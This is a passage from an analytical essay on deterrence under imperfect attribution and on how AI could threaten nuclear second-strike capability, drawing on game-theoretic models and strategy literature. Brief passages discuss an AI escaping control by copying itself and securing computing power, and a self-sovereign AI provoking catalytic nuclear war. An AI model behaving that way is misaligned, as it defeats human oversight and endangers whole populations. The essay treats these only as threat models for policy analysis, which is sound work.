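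The process doesn't escalate indefinitely, because suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to one another. If A and B both doubled their attacks, each would look just as suspicious as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies that nobody has a reason to change. They contrast this with models of crime waves, in which more crime overstretches the police, so the same town can settle at either a high or a low level of crime.

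If A is a group that nothing can deter, the defender is in a worse position. In the model, an attacker that gains more from an attack than it could lose to retaliation will use every opportunity. In the example, when evidence pointed to B, the probability that B was guilty would then be only 0.32. B, which retaliation had held to 20 percent of its opportunities, could use almost 43 percent before becoming a likely enough culprit to punish. The model leaves out sponsorship, but a state in B's position would have an obvious reason to tolerate or equip a noisy group of hackers.

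How much cover B gets depends on how alike the attacks look. If the evidence pointed to the right culprit 99 percent of the time, the probability that B was guilty would still be about 0.95, however often A attacked. For much of the history of computer attacks, an attack's difficulty has been evidence of who was behind it, since few groups outside governments could carry out the hardest operations. AI could weaken that evidence by giving small groups the same abilities, and it could help attackers copy the methods of known hacking groups. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists the loss of confident attribution among the effects that defence planners should expect.

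The same arithmetic gives a defender another reason to block small groups' attacks, because doing so can make evidence against a state more reliable. Suppose A, a small group, attacks at every opportunity, while B, a more capable state, again attacks at only 20 percent of them. If the defender stops nine in ten of A's attempts but only half of B's, successful attacks by the two are equally common, and the probability that B is guilty when the evidence points to it is again 0.70. An AI defender restricted to patching and blocking could therefore make retaliation against states more credible, provided it stops small groups more reliably than states.

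Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) reach a more pessimistic conclusion with an earlier model in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*. They divide attackers into those the victim can hurt by blaming them and those it can't, and find that the second kind always attacks, however good the attribution or defences. The conclusion about defences follows largely from an assumption that an attacker's gain can shrink but never become a loss. In reality, an attempt that costs money and nearly always fails is a loss, so denial can deter even an attacker who fears no punishment.

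Edwards and colleagues apply immunity to some states as well as to small groups. A state may have it if the victim has no suitable way to respond. They observe that the United States has industrial secrets worth stealing, while a country such as North Korea may have few that the United States would want, so such a country need not fear retaliation in kind.

### When better evidence backfires

In Baliga and colleagues' model, some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence. One is reducing false alarms, such as the Democratic National Committee's 2018 report of an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party. With fewer false alarms, the remaining alarms are better evidence of real attacks, so the government has more reason to act on them. Detecting more attacks also strengthens deterrence if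 the defender always identifies the culprits in the additional cases. So does becoming better at detecting attacks in general without becoming worse at telling the culprits apart.

A defender may even be better off missing some attacks. After Solar Sunrise, the United States had reason to doubt that it could tell Iraqi intruders from teenagers. Baliga and colleagues argue that if this doubt made it unwilling to punish a real Iraqi attack, it would have been better off not detecting the teenagers. Evidence pointing to Iraq would then have been more reliable, and the teenagers would have behaved as before because they weren't facing retaliation anyway.

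This applies only to deterrence by punishment. In the model, an attack does the defender the same harm whether or not the defender notices it. A real defender that notices an intrusion can cut it short and repair the flaw, so few network operators would want to miss one. The practical lesson is only that a government shouldn't expect many new alerts with no clear source to help it deter anyone.

It may even make deterrence worse. In one of Baliga and colleagues' hypothetical examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest leave a characteristic trace. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, leave the same trace, or leave one that is unmistakably Saudi. Iran retaliates after either kind of trace, and as a result Israel uses 80 percent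 of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50 percent.

Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. The Saudi trace is no longer conclusive, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which makes the Israeli trace less reliable too. Iran's confidence that an attack with an Israeli trace came from Israel falls from 76 percent to 67 percent, below its threshold for punishing. Iran therefore punishes no attacks, even though it detects more of them, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

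Better evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. Finding the snippet makes them certain who attacked. But when they don't find it, a suspicious connection from a North Korean server looks more like a false alarm than before, because a real attack might have contained the snippet. In Baliga and colleagues' numerical version of this example, the United States retaliates after two thirds of such ambiguous signals before the discovery and one third afterwards. North Korea goes from attacking at a quarter of its opportunities to attacking at a third.

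Baliga and colleagues conclude that seeking too much certainty about who attacked is usually a mistake. A defender that is already confident enough to retaliate gains little deterrence from becoming surer, and loses some whenever the expected proof fails to appear. Both effects require attackers to know how good the defender's evidence is. A defender that improves its methods secretly can only benefit, because its retaliation becomes more accurate and attackers don't change tactics in response. Officials should therefore probably be selective about which forensic advances they publicize.

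The model also predicts that an attacker able to pose as others will tend to choose those that are aggressive, easy to imitate, easy to detect or easy to identify. Being easy to identify matters because if evidence pointing to a country is nearly always right, investigators who find it will look no further.

### What a defender should promise in advance

In the model so far, the defender decides how to respond only after the attack, once it has seen the evidence, so it considers only the risk of punishing the wrong party. A defender that can commit to a response beforehand, for example through military doctrine, can also consider how that response will affect future decisions to attack. Baliga and colleagues find that every attacker then attacks less often or equally often.

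The best commitment can require less retaliation after some incidents. In another example, the defender may see nothing, weak evidence or strong evidence. Strong evidence is three times as likely after an attack as without one, but weak evidence is equally likely either way. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either kind of evidence, because attacks are so common that even weak evidence leaves a 50 percent chance of guilt. With the best commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. The attacker then holds back when the gain would be small, whereas without the commitment it attacks at every opportunity.

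Retaliating on the weak evidence had deterred nobody, because that evidence was no less likely to appear when a would-be attacker held back. A 2010 proposal by Richard Clarke, the former White House counterterrorism coordinator, and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory has the same problem, because the location of a server is often poor evidence of who attacked. As retaliation deters more real attacks, a growing share of the remaining alarms will be false. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga warns that someone who wanted a war between the United States and another power could exploit a policy of automatic retaliation.

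The defender should also aim its strongest promises of retaliation at attackers that are easy to identify or close to indifferent between attacking and holding back, rather than at whoever attacks most. Baliga and colleagues use this to criticise the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy, which concentrated on Russia and China. The same reasoning counts against threatening groups that no threat will deter. When the defender commits to its responses in advance, one attacker's behaviour affects the others less, so an undeterrable group no longer always makes everyone else bolder. If the defender has promised to punish states on clear evidence, whatever small groups are doing, those states can hide less easily among the small groups' attacks.

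These results are fairly encouraging for a restricted AI defender. A rule against striking back on ambiguous evidence weakens deterrence only slightly, and may not weaken it at all. Requiring human approval is more of a problem when the evidence is clear, because the attacker may hope that the humans will be too afraid to retaliate. A government could reduce that hope by deciding in advance how it will respond in the clearest cases, and by keeping the weapons for that response outside the AI system.

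Adding a milder weapon can make the defender less safe. Baliga and colleagues compare a defender that can retaliate only with a destructive weapon with one that can also choose a weaker response, such as a small cyberattack. When the evidence is uncertain, the second defender is tempted to choose the weaker response because a mistake would do less harm, and attackers know this. Adding a more destructive option always strengthens deterrence in the model, although they acknowledge that the model leaves out dangers such as normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons. By the same logic, banning an AI from minor counter-hacking needn't weaken deterrence if the government keeps stronger means of retaliation.

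### Whether boasting helps

Attackers may also be unsure how strongly the defender can retaliate. A government can parade its missiles, but many cyber weapons depend on flaws that the target hasn't noticed, and demonstrating such a weapon gives the target a chance to fix the flaw. Governments therefore make claims about their cyber weapons that nobody can check. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, ask whether such claims can deter anyone.

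Welburn and colleagues model one attacker and a defender whose ability to retaliate is either high or low. The defender knows which it is and can announce either without penalty. The attacker hears the announcement and decides whether to attack. The defender then sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate. Welburn and colleagues prove that the defender can't always announce the truth. If the attacker believed every announcement, one type of defender would gain by posing as the other, and the announcements would stop being believable.

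Announcements can still deter attacks when they are only partly truthful, meaning that a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes does too. An earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), gives a numerical example in which such announcements modestly lower the probability of attack, from 0.772 when announcements carry no information to 0.715.

In a second case, the announcements raise the probability of attack from 0.260 to 0.729, but the defender's expected loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249, where being attacked counts as a loss of 1. When attacks are frequent, the defender punishes an innocent party less often, and more of the attacks come when the defender is strong enough to respond well. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence".

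The result depends heavily on how much the defender gains from retaliating. In this case, a strong defender that retaliates correctly recovers 90 percent of its losses from the attack. That might be realistic for an intrusion that a counterattack can interrupt, but not for a pathogen or a wrecked power station, where retaliation restores almost nothing. A government would therefore be unwise to invite attacks of that kind.

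Neither case brings the probability of attack to zero, and Welburn and colleagues show that nothing can in their model. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would know that every alarm was false and would never retaliate, which would make attacking safe. The defender therefore takes its evidence seriously only if some attacks occur. A binding promise to retaliate could solve this problem, but the defender in their model can't make one.

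### Anonymous attackers still want something

All of these models assume that the defender needs to know who the attacker is. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that this exaggerates the attribution problem, because retaliation works by harming things the attacker values, and a defender can often identify those without knowing the attacker's name.

Blagden defines coercion as imposing costs on someone to change their behaviour. An anonymous attacker who wants a government to withdraw its troops has to make that wish known, or the government can't comply. The defender then knows something the attacker cares about and can threaten it. Several governments may share that interest, but damaging it will hurt the guilty one, whichever it is. In Blagden's example, Russia would not need to know which NATO member had attacked it, because it could threaten something that all the members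 value.

Blagden's main illustration is Stuxnet. Iran could work out without forensic evidence that the attack had come from Israel, the United States or one of their allies, all of which cared about the security of America's partners in the Middle East. Blagden believes that Iran retaliated against the whole group, using proxies against Israel and launching cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Arabia's state oil company in 2012. He thinks Iran had failed to deter the attack because it was militarily weak, and that the attackers' anonymity mattered little.

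Blagden's argument partly fits the model of Baliga and colleagues, where the signal includes everything the defender knows, so motive is one more clue to the culprit. He adds the idea of punishing a set of suspects together, which greatly raises the chance of hitting the guilty one. But the innocent suspects suffer too. They may become enemies, and they have less reason to hold back next time if they expect to be punished for their allies' attacks anyway. Blagden accepts that collective punishment is sometimes worth these harms, if the stakes are high enough and the defender is powerful enough.

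The argument works best for an attacker that needs its victim to do something, which a saboteur doesn't. Stuxnet's damage to Iran's centrifuges set back the country's nuclear programme whether or not Iran changed its policy, and the operation worked best while Iran blamed faulty parts. Blagden concedes that Stuxnet was covert attrition, but replies that the attackers used the damage for coercion elsewhere and that their interests were easy to guess. Those interests were easy to guess because few capable actors had a strong motive. Many governments and groups might like to see an American power grid fail, so a blackout alone would be little evidence of which of them had caused it.

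Theft doesn't require the victim's cooperation either. Blagden points out that a thief often reveals itself by using stolen secrets, as China did when it incorporated data on the American F-35 fighter into its own aircraft. But a thief can use other secrets less visibly, and by the time a new weapon appears the theft may be years old. Blagden excludes people who steal purely for money. A ransom demand reveals that a gang wants money, but almost everyone does, so it hardly narrows the list of suspects or gives the defender much to threaten.

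An attack made in revenge may reveal the attacker's grievance, but by the time the defender identifies it, the attacker already has what it wanted. If millions of people share the grievance, punishing them would mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with the attack. Blagden notices a similar problem with activists who leak secrets, because much of the public that the government is supposed to protect also values openness in public life.

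Some attackers make no demands. Blagden accepts that people who hack for the thrill of it may be truly anonymous and beyond retaliation, and the same would apply to a sect that wants mass death for its own sake. Writing in 2020, he was reassured that such people are unlikely to have the means for a catastrophic attack, because states and large companies keep pushing the technology out of their reach. That reassurance depends on a gap in ability between states and individuals, which capable AI tools could narrow.

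So anonymity probably protects a state less than it protects a small group. A state usually has continuing disputes, policies and allies that reveal its motives, and it often attacks because it wants a concession. This makes attribution somewhat more reliable where it matters most in Baliga and colleagues' model, in separating B from A. But a defender that relies on motive also invites deception. Blagden himself imagines Russia attacking American forces in Asia in a way that appears to benefit China.

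He suggests that a wrongly suspected government could prove its innocence by giving up whatever it stood to gain. The defender would then move on to the next most likely beneficiary. This could work if the gain were a disputed island, but it is hard to see how a government could give up the advantage it gains from a rival's disabled fleet. In a crisis, the defender also might not wait for it to try.

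### When the culprit is known and nobody retaliates

Baliga and colleagues assume that retaliation would be credible if the defender knew who was responsible (in their notation, *y* is never negative). They do this to separate the effects of uncertain attribution from the older problem of credibility. They suggest that a government might want to retaliate to disrupt an attack in progress, protect its reputation or satisfy a public demand for revenge.

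The assumption may be false against a peer state. If retaliation would start a war that the defender fears more than the original attack, *y* is negative. The defender will then not retaliate however strong the evidence, because the chance that a suspect is innocent can't fall below zero. The Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, considers effective cyber deterrence primarily a question of political resolve and secondarily a technical one. Blagden lists several attacks on American and allied companies, including the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, that the United States failed to deter although it identified the culprits and was far stronger than they were. But he argues that these attacks did limited damage, and that resolve would grow with the severity of an attack.

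Alliances complicate resolve further. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition whose members vote on whether to retaliate, and compares voting rules by how well they deter. Requiring more votes should reduce the risk of punishing an innocent country, but it will probably also let more guilty ones escape. Deterrence depends on how much attacking raises a potential attacker's risk of retaliation, and a stricter rule could increase or decrease that difference.

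The models also assume that the defender can still retaliate after an attack. Blagden thinks an attacker would find it hard to be sure beforehand that it could disable the defender's means of retaliation, but warns that fear of such an attack could push both sides to strike first in a crisis.

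## What an AI defender must achieve against a rival state

Against a rival state, an AI defender's most important job is to preserve its side's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. A rival that could disable that side's weapons would hardly need to hide its identity. The defender does not have to win every contest. Even if the rival steals files, shuts down a port or builds a smarter AI, it will still have good reason to avoid a major attack as long as it expects devastating retaliation.

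Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described how the nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and bombs on aircraft, so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. Lalwani listed three ways to remove that ability. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could cut the networks that carry the order to launch, or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

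### Enough to retaliate, or enough to win

American strategists argued throughout the Cold War about whether the ability to retaliate was enough. Bernard Brodie wrote in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, turned this idea into a standard for buying weapons. He judged that the Soviet Union would not attack if the United States could still destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in response, and that more weapons than that would add little. Richard Nixon, at his first press conference as president in 1969, said he preferred the word "sufficiency" to "superiority".

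Colin Gray and Keith Payne took the other side in *Victory Is Possible* (1980). They thought the United States could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear exchange that it expected to be suicidal. They wanted a plan to defeat the Soviet state while limiting American deaths to about 20 million, a number they thought the country could recover from.

Academics and American governments still disagree about how much nuclear superiority matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold that the relative size of two arsenals matters little unless one side can be almost certain of destroying the other's completely, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. American governments have long preferred "damage limitation", which means targeting the enemy's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they can do. Its supporters see a great difference between losing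 two cities and losing 20. They also argue that a rival will take American threats more seriously if it thinks the United States could limit the damage.

The two camps disagree mainly about *w* in the earlier inequality, the chance that the defender would retaliate. Superiority may raise *w*, since retaliating is easier for a government that expects to survive the reply. But superior forces also threaten the rival's ability to retaliate, which gives the rival a reason to fire early in a crisis. A country that only wants to avoid attack can probably manage with sufficiency. Superiority is more useful to a country that also wants to protect distant allies or force concessions, though Winter-Levy doubts that it helps much even then. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters that Moscow considers vital.

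### How good the defences have to be

To see what sufficiency asks of a defender, let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *k* the attacker's own cost, and *r* the chance that the means of retaliation survive. *G* now stands for what success itself would be worth, before any allowance for failure. As before, *a* is the chance of correct attribution and *C* the cost that retaliation imposes. Deterrence holds when

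*s* × *G* < *k* + *a* × *r* × *w* × *C*

The table uses illustrative numbers, with *G* = 10, *k* = 1, *C* = 100 and *w* = 0.5.

| Situation | *a* | *r* | Right-hand side | *s* must stay below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiable attacker, secure retaliation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 37 | no limit |
| Mostly anonymous attacker, secure retaliation | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Identifiable attacker, retaliation nearly disabled | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.25 | about 0.33 |
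| No retaliation possible | any | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

An identifiable state that cannot disarm the defender can expect to lose more than it gains from an attack, even one that is certain to succeed. The defender doesn't need near-perfect protection for its forces, either. With *a* at 0.9, the attacker still expects a net loss until *r* falls to 0.2. If the attacker's loss from retaliation would be 1,000 instead of 100, *r* can fall to 0.02. One surviving submarine therefore matters a great deal, since, as Winter-Levy notes, it may carry as many as 200 warheads.

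In the formula, *s* and *r* are separate quantities, but in an attack on the retaliatory forces themselves, *s* almost determines *r*, because success means that *r* has collapsed. So a defender can tolerate a high *s* for attacks on ports, banks and most military systems, but not for attacks on its submarines or the communication links used to command them.

Against groups that fear no retaliation (the bottom row of the table), a defender has to stop more than nine attempts in ten to make each one unprofitable. Even that may not be enough. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, it is worth 0.2 on average, and a group that had to spend 1 on it would give up. But if AI tools cut the cost to 0.1, an attempt becomes worthwhile, and a group that fails can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. To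 keep that chance below 10 percent, the defender would have to limit each attempt to roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

Treating attempts as independent is a simplification, because a hundred attempts that exploit the same flaw will all fail once somebody repairs it. But the attempts may also come from a hundred different groups, and if the defender can't deter them, it has to stop every group.

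### Four ways AI could break deterrence

Nicholas Generous, Brian Cook and Jason Pruet wrote *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They describe four ways deterrence could fail, most of which correspond to terms in the condition above.

A technical breakthrough might leave the United States unable to respond to an attack, which would push *r* towards zero. Generous and his co-authors doubt that upgrades to existing weapons could keep up with AI-driven research. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Generous and his co-authors would rather the United States prepare a wide variety of weapons, including designs it developed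 but chose not to deploy, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit that this could invite an arms race.

AI might make confident attribution impossible. It could help produce weapons that are much harder to trace than a nuclear missile, such as a pathogen that takes a long time to cause symptoms, or it could flood investigators with disinformation.

AI could also let a minor clash escalate into a major war without the usual intermediate steps. The three researchers ask whether the United States would strike first if China were about to use a new AI-designed weapon against Taiwan, and whether data centres and AI scientists would be lawful targets. Governments haven't settled these questions, so a state could cross a rival's red line by accident. Deterrence would then fail even with *a*, *r* and *w* all close to one, because the state didn't know which action would bring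 retaliation.

The remaining danger is a powerful AI outside anyone's control. Generous and his co-authors think an AI able to copy itself and secure its own computing power might not respond to sanctions, legal liability or even force. They recommend studying such systems on a machine with no outside connections, keeping defensive methods out of AI training data, and preparing response teams.

They are probably right that threats wouldn't work, but their reasoning has a gap, because they describe the AI as self-preserving, and a system that acts to preserve itself has something to lose. The harder problems for deterrence are that nobody could reliably carry out the threat against many scattered copies, and that no government could credibly promise to leave the AI alone if it behaved, so it would face pursuit whatever it did, as al-Qaeda did after 2001.

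An uncontrolled AI could also turn deterrence between states against them. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, revives an old worry about "catalytic" war, in which a third party provokes or worsens a nuclear conflict between two others. Strategists usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power or an ally, and later as a terrorist group. Panda suggests it could be an AI acting for itself. Each state might then retaliate as planned, but against a country that had done nothing.

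### Whether AI can find and destroy retaliatory forces

Much of the recent debate is about *r*. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine AI that reveals the positions of submarines (a "transparent ocean"), AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, and a missile shield that removes a rival's ability to strike back. A state with all three would hold what they call a "strategic monopoly". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that autonomous weapons might knock out command centres especially fast.

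In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike must prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles it still manages to launch. The attacker's leaders must also overcome their horror of using nuclear weapons. Pimpale believes that the main obstacle has been money, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold for whichever country leads in AI. That country could then afford radar satellites that watch the whole ocean, tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and missiles accurate enough to carry very small warheads. He thinks these smaller warheads might reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

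Pimpale's figures don't quite support the tenfold saving. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development take 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the old total, so spending would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale argues that the price of components also largely pays for brainwork. For example, a device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost more than $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

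Even a tenfold saving might not be enough for missile defence. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. He supposes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make the two prices equal, and Winter-Levy points out that attackers can add decoys far more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors. He cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

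Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so hunters rely mostly on low-frequency sound in a noisy ocean. Nuclear submarines are quiet enough that they sometimes collide. Pimpale hopes to detect them from orbit by the faint wakes they leave on the surface, or with lasers that reach 200 metres down in clear weather. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI for the journal *International Security*. He found a real improvement only in AI that processes passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, and he called that improvement incremental. None of the technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to the missile submarines that are hard to find today.

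Pimpale accepts that satellites would sight a submarine only occasionally, and that following one would take underwater drones. In O'Connor (2026), *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution says "basic problems of physics" limit communication with a distant underwater drone. Boeing's large Orca drone is about five years late, and the American military's Manta Ray may need another decade. *AI below the waterline* (2026), a Brookings study by Jones and David Victor, concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now.

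Trucks carrying missiles are easier targets. Satellites can see the ground, and states already have plenty of pictures of these vehicles because China parades them through Beijing. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to search and bombard. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster. None of this requires an AI as good as the attacker's. AI may even help the defender hide launchers more than it helps the attacker find them. Lonergan cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who expects AI to work as a "fog of war machine" that improves military deception.

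Recent wars show how vulnerable poorly hidden forces are. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites Israel's Operation Rising Lion, which badly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers. It argues that China's reliance on new silos leaves its forces more exposed than its warhead count suggests. However, bombers parked at an airfield are a much easier target than submarines at sea, and neither campaign came close to disarming a nuclear power.

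The sceptics' case depends on defenders having time to respond. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. A sudden advance in AI could give a state a similar advantage. Winter-Levy worries most about better analysis of data that a state already collects, because a rival might not notice the improvement, whereas it would see thousands of new satellites. In a thought experiment in an OpenAI paper on international security, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. Before the last Columbia-class submarine first went on patrol, the science would already have passed the level planners expected at the end of the class's service life. Sanchez's findings give no sign that this acceleration has begun, but a submarine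 fleet designed to last until late in the century can't be replaced quickly.

So the evidence suggests that submarines will survive for at least the next several years, but it is weaker for mobile launchers. States can also act on the fear of a disarming strike before anyone can carry one out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such strikes even if a superintelligent AI planned them, but warn that unjustified worries might still make states quick to launch in a crisis. A state that feels vulnerable may build more warheads or let junior officers launch them, and both raise the risk of an accident.

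### Whether a decisive AI lead would end the second strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further than Pimpale and argues that a decisive lead in AI leaves the loser with no second strike. In Tan's model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. The winner takes a prize *V*. The AI may also escape control and ruin both countries, a loss of *D* for each.

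Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *I* the cost of attempting it, and *D* the cost of the retaliation that follows if it fails. Striking first pays only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Suppose that *I* is 1, *π* is 0.5 and *D* is 100. The prize, *V*, then has to exceed 102. If *D* rises to 1,000, *V* has to exceed 1,002, so more destructive weapons make the standoff safer. In the AGI race, *π* is the chance that the new AI stays under control. A disaster hits both states whichever of them deploys the AI, so a state that holds back suffers the same *D* as one that goes ahead, and *D* doesn't affect the choice. If the loser gets nothing, racing beats waiting whenever *V* exceeds *I* / *π*, which is 2 in this example.

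The mathematics is sound, but Tan assumes rather than derives that the winner dominates the loser completely. A loser with missile submarines at sea on the day its rival deployed AGI could still destroy the rival's cities. Tan also finds that a penalty falling only on the state that deploys does not drop out, and can hold back the race. The threat of nuclear retaliation against a winner that tried to exploit its lead would be roughly such a penalty. The argument therefore succeeds only if the AI lead also lets the winner destroy or block the loser's weapons, and Pimpale and Sanchez disagree about whether it would.

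Technical dominance doesn't always bring political control. Winter-Levy notes that the United States alone had nuclear weapons for a few years after 1945 and did not use that advantage to disarm the Soviet Union. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, the winner of a race to AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, but if AGI undermines deterrence, other countries will take great risks to save their deterrents, endangering everyone, including the winner.

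Safety limits such as testing and human oversight take time, and in Tan's race a state that loses time may lose everything. A state with a secure second strike can tolerate falling somewhat behind. Protecting the submarines may therefore do more for AI safety than a few months' lead would, because it lets the state accept the delays that caution brings.

### What a restricted defender has to protect outright

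A restricted AI defender can tolerate many losses, but it must protect its retaliatory forces, the links that command them, the warning system and the ability to establish who attacked. It can do most of this work under strict limits, because hiding submarine schedules, designing decoys and searching for intruders involve only the defender's own forces and systems.

The command links may need the most attention. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists their functions, from maintaining the weapons and watching for threats to deciding on a response and carrying it out. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten it. Delaying the network by an hour, without disabling all of it, might give an attacker enough time to hunt down launchers that would otherwise have fired.

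States have ways around a broken link. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The attacker also can't rehearse, since testing malware on a real nuclear network might look like the start of a war. But Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its systems. It would then refuse to back down because it believed *r* was high, while its rival knew otherwise. Constantly searching for intruders would help to prevent this, and AI can do it well under human supervision.

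Nuclear warning systems are also prone to missing attacks and raising false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. An AI that missed fewer attacks would raise *r*, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), bias in this assessment contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet commanders raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

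Some strategists would solve the problem of broken command links by automating retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if an attack had killed its leaders. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI version. Such a system would raise both *r* and *w*, and a restricted defender's rules would forbid it. But a country whose submarines can survive for weeks doesn't need one. Its leaders can wait until they know what has happened, so they lose very little by requiring human approval. The pressure for automation comes from forces that a government must use within minutes or lose, such as missiles in silos.

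Human approval does not guarantee good judgement. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. He calls keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, partly because the nuclear powers have not agreed on what it means. He also wants them to give up plans for prompt counterattack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) adds that governments are already putting AI into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards.

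The defender must also protect its ability to attribute attacks, because retaliatory forces that survive an attack, such as submarines, don't deter an attacker who expects to escape blame. It has to keep network logs, satellite images and laboratory samples where an attacker can't alter them. A restricted AI has a small advantage here. If its rules require it to record its actions for human auditors, investigators can more easily separate what it did from what an intruder did.

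### Attacks too small to punish

A secure second strike does little to deter espionage, theft or slow sabotage. Every major power spies, and none would believe a rival's threat to bomb it for spying. Suppose stealing a weapon design is worth 5 to a rival, and the chance of retaliation is only 1 in 100. With *a* at 0.9, *r* at 0.8, *C* at 100 and *k* at 1, the right-hand side of the condition is 1.72. The defender must then keep the theft's chance of success below about 0.34, even though it knows who the thief is and its own missiles are safe. In practice, any retaliation would also do much less harm than a *C* of 100 represents, so the defences would have to be better still. Lonergan observes that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general, but have had more success deterring specific attacks in particular contexts.

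Sabotage can exploit the same gap. A rival that damages one transformer or corrupts one shipment of parts at a time may never do enough at once to provoke retaliation, but after five years the total damage could be as bad as that of an open attack. The defender could announce that it will respond to the accumulated harm, but it would have to show that the same rival caused a long series of breakdowns.

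These small attacks can also weaken the second strike. A spy who copies submarine patrol plans lowers *r* without breaking anything, and an intruder reading messages on a command network may be able to block them later. A thief who copies the defender's AI model can run it without the limits the defender set. A patient state can make 100 attempts at such targets as easily as a small group can, and if failures go unpunished, the 87 percent figure applies to the state too.

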